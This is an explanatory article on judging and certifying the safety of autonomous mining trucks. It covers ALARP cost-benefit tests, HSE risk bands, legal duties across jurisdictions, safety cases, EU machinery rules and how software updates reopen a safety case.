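Suppose that, with manual trucks, the example mine expects 0.10 deaths a year: 0.08 among truck drivers and 0.02 among everyone else in the pit. Automation eliminates the first risk and raises the second to 0.03. Total expected deaths fall by 70%, so the trucks are much safer than human drivers overall, but the risk to the people still in the pit rises by half. The mine would expect one such death every 33 years instead of every 50, and no manager could detect that change from the accident record.

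Those numbers are invented, and no published comparison shows whether the risk to these groups has risen or fallen. But there is evidence that they face much of the remaining danger. Haight and Burgess-Limerick found 53 incidents with autonomous haul trucks in Western Australia's public database for January 2010 to May 2021. The most common type was a manually driven vehicle entering an autonomous truck's path, which happened 18 times and led to seven collisions. WorkSafe WA's *Reportable incidents* notes that light vehicles are over-represented in collisions at mines generally, so automation didn't create this problem.

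Recovering a stopped truck is a newer risk, because someone has to walk up to a machine that may still be under computer control. WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 286* describes an incident in which two trucks drove forward as workers tried to board them.

Companies and workers can disagree about who is still exposed to autonomous machines. After incidents with autonomous trucks at Escondida, its copper mine in Chile, BHP said it had "totally eliminated" people's exposure while material was being moved in the pit (Mining Weekly, *Escondida mine union warns of self driving truck accidents*, 2025). The union's head replied that workers still do other jobs in the area, such as maintaining roads (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *BHP's Escondida mine union reports safety concerns*). A comparison with human drivers can't settle that dispute unless it includes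 road crews and the hours they spend near the trucks.

The choice of human driver also affects the comparison. A driverless truck can easily be safer than a tired driver in an old truck. It is fairer to compare it with an alert driver whose truck has modern collision warnings, since a mine could buy those warnings instead of driverless trucks. An alert driver can also see that a road is wet and warn colleagues by radio, whereas the driverless trucks at Jimblebar relied on traction controls and on people to set lower speed limits.

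An average rate also leaves out how failures spread. One driver's bad decision usually affects one truck, while a faulty update can affect every truck that receives it. "Safer than a human driver" is a reasonable minimum. A manufacturer also needs separate evidence for each group of people who still work around the machine, and a limit on how many machines a single fault can affect at once.

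## Judging the risk that remains

Once a manufacturer has evidence of how often its machines fail and how often they don't detect people, it still has to decide whether the machines are safe enough to ship. Engineers can start by using that evidence to estimate how many deaths to expect.

*Safety engineering approaches and system analysis methods for autonomous mobile machinery* (Tiusanen, Malm and colleagues, 2021) describes one way to judge the remaining risk, called *layer of protection analysis*. The method comes from the chemical industry, and ISO 17757 mentions it for autonomous machines. Engineers estimate how often a dangerous situation arises and multiply that by the chance that each independent protection fails.

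After the example mine closes its haul roads, three people a year still step in front of a truck, and the detector misses 1% of them. Suppose a truck kills two out of three of the people it misses:

3 × 0.01 × 2/3 = 0.02 deaths a year, or one in 50 years

With the same trucks, if the barriers let 15 people a year through instead of three, the mine would expect 0.1 deaths a year, or one every ten years.

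### A test from a coal mine

The best-known test for whether such a risk is acceptable comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 British case. The Court of Appeal considered whether it was "reasonably practicable" to secure the roof and sides of a mine road. The case was a personal-injury claim, not a criminal case, according to SHP's *Legislation and proportionality*.

Lord Justice Asquith held that "reasonably practicable" means less than "physically possible". The owner has to weigh the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it. To be excused, the owner must show "a gross disproportion between them", with the risk insignificant compared to what averting it would take. Lord Justice Tucker added that the greater the risk, the less the cost should count.

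Safety engineers call the resulting principle ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable". Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), bases its guidance for inspectors on the Edwards judgment. In HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, the presumption is that a company will adopt a safety measure unless it can show that the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. So a measure can be compulsory even if it costs more than it is worth in an ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

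HSE says that spending £1 million to save five employees from bruised knees is obviously grossly disproportionate, while spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people obviously isn't. Most decisions about haul trucks fall between these two cases.

### Three bands of risk

Weighing costs isn't the whole test, because some risks are too high at any price. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, from 2001, divides risks into three bands by a person's chance of being killed in a year:

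| Band | Yearly risk of death | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | Reduce the risk or stop, barring exceptional reasons |
| Tolerable | Between those limits and 1 in a million | Reduce the risk until further cuts would be grossly disproportionate |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Usually nothing more, though the legal duty remains |

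The limit is stricter for the public because the risk is imposed on them in the wider interest of society. HSE calls the figures guidelines, not rigid benchmarks, and says that the upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000, for example, the death rate in British mining and quarrying was about 1 in 14,600, far below the limit for workers.

Suppose 100 people work around the trucks in the example mine. At 0.02 deaths a year, each faces an average risk of 1 in 5,000 a year. That is in the tolerable band, but it is almost three times the British mining rate, and it comes from the trucks alone. At 0.1 deaths a year, the average risk is 1 in 1,000, which is the upper limit of the band.

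An average can hide a much higher risk to a few people. HSE therefore has companies assess the risk to a hypothetical person, such as the one most exposed to the hazard. If a road crew of ten bears half the total risk, each member faces a risk of 1 in 1,000 in the safer mine and 1 in 200 in the other, which is unacceptable. Halving the higher risk would still leave it too high, at 1 in 400, so that mine would have to get people off the roads before weighing costs.

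The bands also show where to spend money. With the roads closed, quickly detected faults in one level d stopping function would add less than 1 in a million to each person's average yearly risk, so better brake electronics would reduce that risk very little.

Tiusanen and colleagues describe two alternatives from railway standards. One is the French principle GAME, which requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as an accepted existing one. Like the promise that a truck will be safer than a human driver, this requirement could be met even if the risk to one group increased.

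The other alternative, minimum endogenous mortality, starts from the natural death rate of children aged 5 to 15 in industrial countries, about 2 in 10,000 a year. Under this principle, no single technical system may add more than a twentieth of that rate, or 1 in 100,000 a year. For the 100 people at the mine, the limit would be 0.001 deaths a year, a twentieth of the lower estimate.

### Would extra sensors be worth the money?

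Suppose a second set of sensors would cost £3 million for the 50 trucks over ten years and halve the expected deaths. To weigh the cost against the benefit, engineers need a monetary value for preventing a death. In November 2026, HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* put the cost of a fatal injury at £2,264,000 in 2025 prices. About three-quarters of this is for the loss of life itself, and the rest is financial, such as lost output.

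| | 0.02 deaths a year | 0.1 deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths averted in ten years | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Value of averting them | £226,400 | £1,132,000 |
| Cost divided by value | 13.3 | 2.65 |

An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject the sensors in both mines. Under ALARP, a mine may reject them only if the ratio in the last row exceeds a *disproportion factor*, above which the cost is grossly disproportionate.

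HSE has no formula for this factor, but it reports rules of thumb from its nuclear inspectors that date back to a 1987 public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station. These rules allow a factor of up to 3 for workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* calls a factor above 10 "unlikely" even for an explosion that would kill 20 people.

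At 0.02 deaths a year, even a factor of 10 doesn't make the sensors compulsory, because ten times the benefit is £2.26 million, which is less than they cost. At 0.1 deaths a year, the cost is 2.65 times the benefit, so the workers' factor of 3 narrowly makes them compulsory. With a rounded value of £2 million per death, that ratio would be exactly 3. The checklist, which HSE still publishes, uses a 2003 value of £1,336,800. An engineer who copied that figure would get a ratio of 4.5 and leave the sensors out.

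HSE lets companies count the costs of installation, training, maintenance and continuing production losses, which would include output lost if the new sensors caused more needless stops. But companies must subtract any savings. If the sensors also prevented £1 million of collision damage, their net cost would fall to £2 million and the ratios to 8.8 and 1.8. Companies can't use the cost of a deluxe version of a measure, and they can't argue that they are unable to afford the measure.

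The result also depends on when the sensors are fitted. The £3 million is £60,000 a truck. If a manufacturer could build the sensors into a new model for half that, the ratios would halve to 6.6 and 1.3. HSE accepts that an existing plant may have a higher residual risk than a new one for this reason, so sensors could be compulsory on next year's truck but optional on trucks already in use.

The official value also corrects for employers' weak financial incentive to prevent deaths. HSE estimates that employers bear only about £111,200 of the cost of a fatal accident. An employer that counted only its own losses would value averting 0.5 deaths at £55,600 and would not consider spending £3 million.

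### Why good practice comes before the calculation

Before making this calculation, a manufacturer must follow relevant *good practice* or show that its alternative is at least as effective. Good practice means standards of control that HSE recognises as satisfying the law, which can include standards from bodies such as ISO. HSE makes most of its judgements by comparing what a company does with good practice, and the company can't use a cost-benefit analysis to justify a less effective alternative.

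This order makes sense because the people who developed the good practice have already considered the costs, the feasibility and the remaining risk, usually with more experience than a single company has. A fence or a tested stopping function is also easier to inspect than an estimate of 0.02 deaths a year. And if companies could decide on every safeguard by their own calculations, those with the most optimistic estimates would install the fewest.

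For the example truck, good practice would plausibly include a stopping function at level d and controlled entrances to the zone. The manufacturer couldn't drop the level d function even if it calculated that the benefit was worth only a few thousand pounds.

Following the standards may be enough. HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (2003) describes them as a realistic way for designers, manufacturers and suppliers to fulfil their general duties. But a practice can be inadequate even if the whole industry follows it. Companies may also need to do more where a hazard could harm many people at once and the standards don't fully cover the situation.

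Good practice is well developed for brakes and control electronics but much less so for the learned detectors in autonomous machines, and ISO 6135 is still a draft. For new technology, HSE tells companies to follow existing good practice as far as it goes, then ask what else would reduce the risk and do it unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate. So the manufacturer has to rely on the calculation most for detection, where the numbers are least certain.

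HSE's *Policy and guidance on reducing risks as low as reasonably practicable* suggests that designers start with the safest practicable option and move to the next safest only if they can show that the first isn't reasonably practicable. For the truck, the first option might be to keep everyone out of the zone while it runs. The next might be closed roads with both sets of sensors, then closed roads with one set. A designer who starts with the cheapest truck and considers additions one at a time may never examine the option of keeping everyone out.

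HSE also expects a new installation to be no riskier than the best existing ones that do a comparable job. If one manufacturer fits thermal cameras, its rivals don't automatically have to follow, because a few companies' high standards aren't yet recognised good practice. But an inspector may reasonably ask the rivals why they haven't fitted them.

### Who owes the duty

Other legal systems weigh risk and cost differently, and they don't all hold the same party responsible:

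| Place | Who is responsible | Main test |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Designers, manufacturers, importers and suppliers, as well as employers | Safe so far as is reasonably practicable |
| Australia | The business running the mine, with separate duties for designers, manufacturers, importers and suppliers | Safe so far as is reasonably practicable |
| European Union | The manufacturer | Essential safety requirements, in light of the state of the art |
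| United States | The manufacturer and others who sell the product | In many states, whether a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the harm |

In Britain, section 6 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 sets out the manufacturer's duty to people who set, clean or maintain a machine, as well as those who use it. The duty would therefore protect a technician who climbs onto a stopped truck.

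A buyer can take over part of this duty by promising in writing to take specified steps. For example, a mine operator might promise to keep pedestrians off the haul roads. The promise relieves the manufacturer only as far as is reasonable. A manufacturer that knows the mine has no gates would have a weak case for relying on that promise.

The Australian test is close to the British one. The NSW Resources Regulator bases its guideline on section 19 of the Work Health and Safety Act 2011, which puts the primary duty on the business. Under the Act's definition of "reasonably practicable", the business considers cost only after the likelihood and severity of the harm, what people know about the risk, and the available ways to reduce it. Cost then matters mainly if it is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

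Under the European Machinery Directive of 2006, in force until a new regulation replaces it in January 2027, manufacturers must apply a list of essential requirements, taking into account the state of the art when they build the machine and "technical and economic requirements". If a manufacturer can't fully meet a requirement, it must come as close as possible. As sensors improve, a design that was acceptable five years ago may no longer be acceptable.

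The European requirements can also limit the standard that inspectors demand. According to HSE's design guidance, which dates from Britain's time in the EU, inspectors can't demand a higher standard unless the machine is outside the scope of the requirements or the requirements no longer represent the state of the art. Under ALARP, by contrast, an inspector can always ask whether one more measure would be reasonable.

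American design-defect law usually applies after someone has been hurt. In many states, a court weighs the risks of the design against its usefulness and the cost of a safer alternative, without requiring a gross disproportion. On the figures above, a manufacturer could argue that sensors costing 2.65 times their benefit weren't worth fitting. But a jury doesn't have to accept those figures or the official value of a life. Injured workers are generally compensated by their employer's insurance and can't sue the employer for negligence, so the manufacturer is the obvious defendant.

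### Savings can't pay for extra risk

Automation usually makes money for the mine, but Edwards didn't address whether the company may use the savings to justify a higher risk to the people who remain in the pit.

A cost-benefit calculation would allow an alarming increase in risk. Suppose the driverless trucks save £10 million a year. Even if the company multiplied the value of each death by 10, the savings would outweigh 0.44 extra deaths a year, or one about every 27 months. HSE's upper limit is much lower, at a total of 0.1 deaths a year for 100 workers. But a mine that began at 0.02 deaths a year could make its workers' jobs five times as dangerous before reaching that limit.

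The NSW Resources Regulator bans any increase in workers' risk, which rules out this approach. Fairness matters here as much as the arithmetic, because the company keeps the savings while the mechanics and road crews bear the risk.

HSE's rules on transferring risk, which cover safety measures that protect one group but endanger another, are more flexible. If both risks come from the same hazard, the company subtracts the new risk from the benefit. If they come from different hazards, it must reduce the new risk separately as far as is reasonably practicable. It must abandon the measure if the new risk, properly controlled, is still greater than the risk the measure prevents.

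This matters in the earlier comparison with human drivers, where automation eliminated 0.08 driver deaths a year but raised expected deaths among everyone else from 0.02 to 0.03. If a mine treated automation as a safety measure, HSE's rules would probably allow it, since the gain is eight times the added risk. The New South Wales guideline, read strictly, would require the mine to bring expected deaths among everyone else back down to 0.02 first.

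The second set of sensors would do that, cutting the risk to 0.015. Over ten years, they would avert 0.15 deaths but cost 8.8 times the value of that benefit, so a British mine using a factor of 3 could leave them out. The mine in New South Wales would need them or something equally effective.

The stricter rule could keep drivers in dangerous cabs to spare a few mechanics a slightly higher risk. That would be a bad outcome, but a mine should usually be able to avoid it by buying the sensors. They cost £3 million, which is 3% of the £100 million the trucks save over the same ten years. A mine that can't afford that to protect the people still in the pit has a weak case for automating.

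The regulator also acknowledges in its guideline that some workers will face "additional and different risks", so it can't mean to forbid every new hazard from automation. A sensible reading is that no group should end up in more danger overall. For instance, a technician may face a new risk when approaching a stopped truck if other changes reduce the technician's other risks by at least as much.

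### Weak points in the calculation

The most serious objection to this approach is that the probabilities are close to invented. The example depends on whether the expected rate is 0.02 or 0.1 deaths a year, and the mine can't determine that from its own record. The chance of ten years without a death is 82% at the lower rate and still 37% at the higher one.

A manufacturer can partly avoid this problem by calculating the death rate at which the sensors become compulsory. With a factor of 3, that threshold is about 0.088 deaths a year, or one in 11 years. With a factor of 10, it is 0.027, or one in 38 years. The manufacturer then has to show only that the true rate is below the relevant threshold, which is easier than estimating that rate exactly. If it can't, it should fit the sensors, because the burden of proof is on the company.

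HSE is also wary of narrow results because, according to its checklist, some inputs may be uncertain by a factor of 3 or more. Unless the company has already used cautious values, a measure that fails the test by less than that factor isn't clearly unreasonable. If the test uses a factor of 10, the ratio of 13.3 in the safer mine is only a third over the limit, so the case for leaving the sensors out would be weak. If the test uses a factor of 3, the ratio is more than four times the limit, and the case is much stronger.

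Companies also estimate their own costs, and they have a reason to estimate high. If the manufacturer priced the sensors at £4 million instead of £3 million, the ratio in the more dangerous mine would rise from 2.65 to 3.5 and the sensors would no longer be compulsory. Inspectors can challenge padded costs and compare them with what other companies pay, but only if they see the calculation. This is one reason to record it in the safety case.

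The disproportion factor is harder to defend. The courts have given no authoritative guidance on it, and HSE argues each case on its circumstances. This lets inspectors consider things a formula would miss, but two competent engineers can reach opposite conclusions from the same data.

Even the word "gross" is in dispute. Nail (2025), in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, notes that the test was described as "an unjustified gloss on statutory wording" in the judgment in Baker v Quantum, a case Britain's highest court heard in 2011. In November 2025, a government taskforce on nuclear regulation recommended asking only what is proportionate to the risk. Nail's law firm, Burges Salmon, had proposed almost the same wording to the taskforce, so he isn't neutral, but he is probably right that the change would affect far more than nuclear power.

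The government instead plans to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation, according to Reed Smith's *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation*. The Chancellor promised to carry out the government's measures by December 2027 in *Chancellor letter to nuclear regulators and industry* (March 2026). A clear definition would help manufacturers, but a weak one could change what they have to fit. If the factor fell to 1, the sensors would become compulsory only at 0.27 deaths a year, or about one every four years. At that rate, the average risk to the 100 workers would already be well above the upper limit.

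Companies can also use the same argument to justify removing a safeguard, which engineers call *reverse ALARP*. Suppose the safer mine already has the second set of sensors, and maintaining them costs £1 million over ten years. A manager tired of false alarms might argue that £1 million is too much to spend on preventing 0.1 deaths.

HSE lets a company loosen its controls when circumstances change, or when good evidence shows that the hazard is smaller than people thought, as long as the risk remains as low as reasonably practicable. The company may also drop a voluntary measure that goes beyond good practice. If the mine moved all its pedestrian work to another area, it might well be justified in removing the sensors.

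Without such a change, the manager's case for removing the sensors is weaker than the case for never fitting them. The mine has already paid for the sensors, so removing them saves only the £1 million in maintenance, and the ratio falls from 13.3 to 4.4, which is above a factor of 3 but below a factor of 10. Years without an accident wouldn't prove that the sensors are unnecessary, because the sensors may be the reason there were none. Engineers therefore have to estimate the risk without the sensors, as they do when they set a performance level.

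## The safety case, the sign-off and later software updates

The manufacturer puts its reliability targets, test results and cost calculations into the safety case. Readers such as a mine manager or an inspector usually took no part in the work, so the manufacturer also has to explain why the evidence shows that the machine is acceptably safe.

The Global Mining Guidelines Group lists 15 things that the evidence should establish. Most concern the machine and its development, such as whether the developers identified the hazards comprehensively and met the safety requirements. Others concern the people who will work with the machine, including when part of it has failed. If a hazard is still open, the case has to show that someone is controlling the risk and has arranged to resolve the hazard.

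### One argument, from claim to evidence

*The need for systematic approaches in risk assessment of safety-critical AI-applications* (Wolny, Vock and colleagues, 2025) describes a safety case as a tree of claims. The top claim, that the system is safe, follows from smaller claims, which follow from still smaller ones, down to facts that someone can check. Each step may depend on assumptions, and the conclusion holds only if they are true.

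Suppose the example mine lets pickups and graders with drivers use the same roads as its driverless trucks. The top claim is that a truck is acceptably unlikely to hit one of these vehicles. A simplified argument might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Every vehicle with a driver reports its position | Gate records, daily transmitter checks | Mine |
| The truck brakes early enough for a vehicle that reports its position | Stopping calculation, brake tests, 300 staged approaches | Manufacturer |
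| The truck stops if the reports cease | Failure-rate calculation, tests with the radio cut off | Manufacturer, then the mine on its own network |
| The truck usually detects a vehicle that isn't reporting | Detection trials | Manufacturer |

The mine relies mainly on the position reports. The truck's own sensors are a backup, for instance when a pickup's transmitter has failed.

The claim about early braking shows how much can depend on an assumption. Suppose a pickup and the truck are approaching each other in the same lane, both at 40 km/h, and the latest position report may be 2 seconds old. The truck covers 22 metres in those 2 seconds and then needs its usual 42 metres to stop. By the time the truck stops, the pickup has covered 95 metres. The truck therefore has to respond when the reported gap is 159 metres.

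If the pickup were doing 60 km/h, the gap would have to be 207 metres. The manufacturer's argument holds only if drivers keep to 40 km/h, so the mine has to accept that condition and enforce the limit.

If the truck brakes in time in all 300 staged approaches, the 3/n rule puts its failure rate below about 1 in 100. That is weak evidence on its own, so the argument must also include the failure-rate calculations for the brakes and the radio link.

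### Two authors and up to three versions

In its 2023 guideline, the Global Mining Guidelines Group asks both the manufacturer and the mine to write a safety case. The manufacturer argues that the product is safe for a general use, such as underground mining, within stated constraints. To show that the product is also safe at its particular site, the mine describes its training, maintenance and design of the zone, and explains how it has dealt with each of the manufacturer's constraints.

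The supplier and the mining company both identify hazards, because a generic list may leave out hazards specific to the site. The group warns that suppliers may assume technology proven elsewhere will work in a mine, and that mining companies may focus on the product and neglect how it changes people's work.

Dividing the argument makes it clear who is responsible for each part, but one document can omit an assumption that the other relies on. If the 40 km/h limit appears only in an appendix to the manufacturer's case, the mine may never tell its pickup drivers that the trucks' braking depends on it.

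The white paper suggests up to three versions of the safety case. Engineers write a *preliminary* case after reviewing the requirements, an *interim* case after the initial design and early validation, and an *operational* case just before the machines enter service. Only the operational case is essential, but an early version can still lead to design changes. If the preliminary case shows that the mine's radio network sometimes drops out for 5 seconds, the mine can improve the network before it buys 50 trucks. If the dropouts are discovered only a week before start-up, everyone involved has a strong reason to conclude that they are acceptable.

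Safety cases are well established in some other industries, but Wolny and colleagues call them "exceptional" in machinery manufacturing. ISO 12100 and ISO 13849, the standards that shape most of the earlier work, don't cover them. Wolny and colleagues also found no detailed published example for AI in machinery, so a manufacturer writing a safety case for a learned detector has little precedent to follow.

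UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products that focuses on road vehicles, is the nearest thing to a checklist for a safety case. It helps people judge whether the case is reasonably complete and well formed. A manufacturer can use compliance with narrower standards, such as ISO 21448, as part of the argument. But UL 4600 doesn't set an acceptable level of risk, so a complete and well-formed case can still describe a machine that is too dangerous.

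Even the structure of the safety argument is unsettled for machine learning. AMLAS, a popular method, provides ready-made argument patterns for learned components, but Wolny and colleagues report that other researchers found a problem when they applied it. The claim that a detector is safe enough depends on two others, that the training data are good enough and that the trained network is accurate enough. How good the data must be depends on how accurate the network turns out to be, so nobody can settle one claim without the other.

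### Who can refuse at each step

Signing off the machine takes a series of decisions. In the *design review*, engineers compare the design with the safety requirements and agree on a test plan and acceptance criteria. A safety manager at the manufacturer can send the design back. Rejecting a design costs least at this stage, but senior managers can also overrule the safety manager most easily, because the dispute stays inside the company.

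Ideally, testers on the proving ground check one requirement at a time before they try more complicated situations. The Global Mining Guidelines Group suggests that customers watch some of these tests. The manufacturer's test manager can refuse to release the version, and a customer can refuse to take it.

*Conformity assessment* is the check that a product meets legal requirements. The manufacturer or an outside body does it before the product is sold. The manufacturer can decide at this stage not to release the product, and for some products the outside body can withhold its certificate.

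*Commissioning* takes place at the mine. Installers test individual components first, then functions, the whole system and its links to other systems. Their plan should define a successful installation and how incomplete tests will be handled. The mine's project manager can refuse to sign until the installation meets that definition.

In *site validation*, the mine tests the complete system against set criteria. For example, the truck might have to stop at least 20 metres from an approaching pickup every time, including where the radio signal is weakest. The mine combines the manufacturer's test cases with its own, and it can reject a system that falls short. It needs to set the criteria before testing, because someone who has just watched a truck stop 12 metres away may be tempted to accept 12 metres.

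At *handover*, the project team passes the trucks to the people who will run them. The Global Mining Guidelines Group says they should receive the test records, confirmation that someone has dealt with every risk rated unacceptable, and a list of items nobody could test. A mine that commissions its trucks in the dry season, for example, can't test them on a ramp soaked by heavy rain. The operations manager can refuse the trucks, or accept them on condition that they stay off that ramp when it rains. Where the law requires approval, the regulator can refuse too.

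The manufacturer normally hands over its responsibility to the mine during this phase, under the terms of their contract. The mine can therefore become responsible for an untested item that the operations manager overlooks.

*Monitoring* tests the assumptions in both safety cases. The group recommends an up-to-date record of hazards, safety indicators that the system collects automatically where possible, and a named person to watch them. Suppose the mine assumed that three vehicles a year would enter the zone without a working transmitter, but the gates record ten in the first three months. The safety argument has then failed, even if nobody has been hurt. The mine can stop the trucks, and a regulator with the necessary powers can order it to.

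By then, the mine has paid for the trucks and may have laid off its drivers. Refusing becomes more expensive at every step, so there is good reason to write the first safety case early and give its reviewers real authority.

### Europe's check before sale

To sell a machine in the European Union, a manufacturer must complete a conformity assessment, declare that the machine meets the essential health and safety requirements, and attach the CE mark. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) will replace the current Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. IBF Solutions notes that a correction moved the date from 14 January.

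The new regulation excludes farm and forestry tractors that come under the EU's separate tractor law, but it covers machinery mounted on them. It therefore applies more clearly to a driverless haul truck or forwarder than to a driverless tractor.

The regulation adds supervision requirements for autonomous mobile machinery. *The new machinery regulation is published*, by the European farm machinery association CEMA, explains that the machine must send information and alerts to a supervisor, who can stop and restart it. According to de Koning, the machine must not be able to run while the supervisory function is inactive. It must also carry out its safety functions whatever the supervisor orders. If someone in the control room tells the truck to drive on, it still has to stop for the mechanic. CEMA calls having a supervisor a "possibility", so manufacturers may disagree about which machines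 need one.

In most cases, nobody outside the company checks the assessment before the sale. The European Union considers the manufacturer best placed to do it because the manufacturer knows the design and production process in detail. But the manufacturer must keep technical documentation that authorities can ask to see.

For certain higher-risk products, an independent *notified body* has to take part. These include safety components and embedded systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to perform a safety function. One example would be a detector that keeps adjusting itself to the people and vehicles at a mine.

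Wolny and colleagues read this category as excluding a network that stops learning before it goes on sale. Their reading is narrower than that of Piovaccari and colleagues, who describe official certification of all AI-based safety systems. But a frozen network may still need a notified body, because the regulation also lists protective devices that detect people. Wolny and colleagues explain that these devices may need outside assessment if no *harmonised standard* covers them. This is a European standard that gives a product a legal presumption of meeting the requirements it covers.

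No such standard on AI was available under the new regulation in August 2026, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). For now, the maker of a person detector based on machine learning will probably need a notified body. The standards for conventional machinery are also in transition. On 4 September, *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) was still changing the list of standards for the old directive.

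Detectors that keep learning can change their behaviour after the tests, so it makes sense to single them out. But a frozen network can also miss the crouching mechanic, and a detector also changes if the manufacturer replaces its network every month.

The European Commission can add products to the strictest list. A product qualifies if it presents a serious inherent risk and, for example, no harmonised standards cover it or the methods for assessing its risk are uncertain. Learned detectors on heavy machines could plausibly meet all these conditions.

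### How the 2026 changes to the AI Act affect machines

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, would have placed its own requirements on many of the same systems. In July 2026, the EU removed machinery from the products to which the Act's high-risk requirements apply directly. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, by KAN, a German body that represents workplace safety in standards work, reports that this amendment came at short notice and was long contentious.

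Manufacturers will not need a separate assessment under the AI Act. Instead, the European Commission must add matching requirements to the machinery regulation, covering subjects such as risk management, data quality, human oversight and record-keeping. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. Until the machinery regulation has its own harmonised standards on AI, manufacturers can rely on those written for the AI Act.

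In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) criticise the result as a two-year limbo. They imagine a forklift whose AI-controlled emergency brake fails to recognise a worker, with no record to show whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. They argue that standards can't create protections that the law doesn't guarantee.

The same law postponed the AI Act's requirements for other high-risk products to August 2028, so machinery would have faced the same delay anyway. The machinery regulation's general safety requirements will also apply in full from January. The greater concern is that the protection now depends on rules that the European Commission has yet to write.

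In the United States, no federal agency has to approve a driverless haul truck or tractor before it is sold. The Mine Safety and Health Administration approves certain products, such as electrical equipment for mines where a spark could ignite gas, but it doesn't approve autonomous machines in general. Workplace rules, such as California's on tractor operators, can restrict how these machines are used. Otherwise, an American buyer depends on the manufacturer's decision, the terms of the contract and the threat of a lawsuit.

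### What a software update reopens

A safety case describes a particular version of the software. Suppose the manufacturer of the example trucks tries to reduce false alarms with an update that makes the detector wait an extra half second before it triggers the brakes.

The manufacturer should send *release notes* with the update. In the Global Mining Guidelines Group's guideline, these typically cover new features, fixes, known problems, workarounds and suggested tests. The mine then carries out an *impact analysis* to work out which hazards and controls the change affects.

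The analysis of this update should find that the extra half second lowers the safe speed from 33 to 30 km/h at the bend where the mechanic comes into view at 30 metres. The update therefore requires a lower speed limit, even though it appears to concern only nuisance stops.

The update reopens the claim about vehicles that aren't reporting their position, since the truck has to detect them with its sensors. It shouldn't affect the claims that rely on position reports, as long as that part of the software is truly separate. Testers repeat the detection trials and a sample of the others, because a change can break something it wasn't supposed to affect. The mine also decides who needs retraining. A verification checklist has to be complete before the updated trucks go back to work.

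The mine could reduce the risk further by updating a few trucks first. Five trucks would run about 2,500 hours in a month. If they had no accidents, the 3/n rule would rule out only accident rates above about one in 830 hours. A staged start can catch a gross error before it reaches the whole fleet, but it gives almost no evidence about rare ones.

If the update causes trouble, the mine needs a way to return to the previous version, called a *rollback*. The Global Mining Guidelines Group wants suppliers to design for this and mines to have a procedure ready. But restoring the old software may not be enough. Suppose a different update had cut the truck's reaction time from 1 second to half a second, and the mine had raised the limit at the bend to 36 km/h. After a rollback, a truck at that speed would need 35 metres to stop, with only 30 metres in view, so the mine would also have to restore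 the old speed limit.

European law treats updates differently depending on whether the manufacturer planned them. The original risk assessment should cover software updates that the manufacturer foresees when it sells the machine. An unplanned change is a *substantial modification* if it creates a hazard or raises a risk in a way that requires certain new protective measures. Whoever makes the change must then carry out a new conformity assessment and take on the manufacturer's duties. A company that converted ordinary haul trucks to driverless ones in Europe, as Epiroc did at Roy Hill in Australia, would very probably have both obligations.

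This definition may not cover some dangerous updates. The new measures have to be guards or protective devices that require changes to the safety control system, or measures for stability or strength. If an unplanned update makes the detector worse at recognising people, and nobody adds a new device in response, the update arguably falls outside the definition. The main safeguard is then the mine's own impact analysis.

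### Do safety cases confirm what their authors already believe?

Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, makes the main criticism of safety cases in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). People who set out to show a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't. She would rather have engineers look for ways the system could be unsafe, as they do in a hazard analysis.

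The most notorious example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft. In September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who investigated for the government, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the recent safety case had been the best chance to find the design flaws behind the fire. But the people who prepared it widely assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway, because it had flown for more than 30 years. They left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified.

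A manufacturer whose trucks have run for years without an injury could easily make the same assumption. The mining guidance also partly supports Leveson's criticism. The 2023 guideline links updates to the safety case with "being able to sell the concept", and its outline of a typical case includes "what will be concluded from analysis and test evidence". In an early version of the case, this may only be a plan, but it makes it easy for engineers to write the conclusion before running the tests.

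One common response is to have someone independent assess the safety case. The Global Mining Guidelines Group treats this as an option that depends on the safety requirements. Independent assessment can help, but Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ, the independent adviser on the Nimrod project, had failed to do its job properly. An assessor needs time to read the evidence, the expertise to challenge it, and a contract that doesn't penalise them for refusing to approve the case. Small manufacturers find this hard to afford, and about 98% of companies in Europe's machinery sector are small or medium-sized.

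A more direct reply is to make the search for counter-evidence part of the case. For each claim, a reviewer has to look for ways it could be false. In the shared zone, a contractor might move a transmitter from one pickup to another, or a high rock wall might distort a reported position. The reviewer tests each possibility and records the result in the case, including any remaining doubt. The manufacturer could even judge reviewers by how many serious flaws they find, to give them a reason to keep looking.

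Wolny and colleagues suggest using the case's structure to find what its authors don't know, then collecting field data on those points. In the example, the gate records provide such data on the assumption about transmitters. These data make the case easier to disprove after release, but they can't help with the first few months of operation.

Defenders can also point out that engineers without a safety case still have biases, and that outsiders find it harder to challenge unwritten reasoning. Both points seem right, but they show only that a safety case can help. Wolny and colleagues, who favour the method, acknowledge that the empirical evidence for its value is weak, partly because good experiments would be slow and expensive. Until the evidence improves, a manager deciding whether to sign should give more weight to the tests and to what the reviewers tried to disprove than to how convincing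 the document is.

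## What documented incidents show about the release decision

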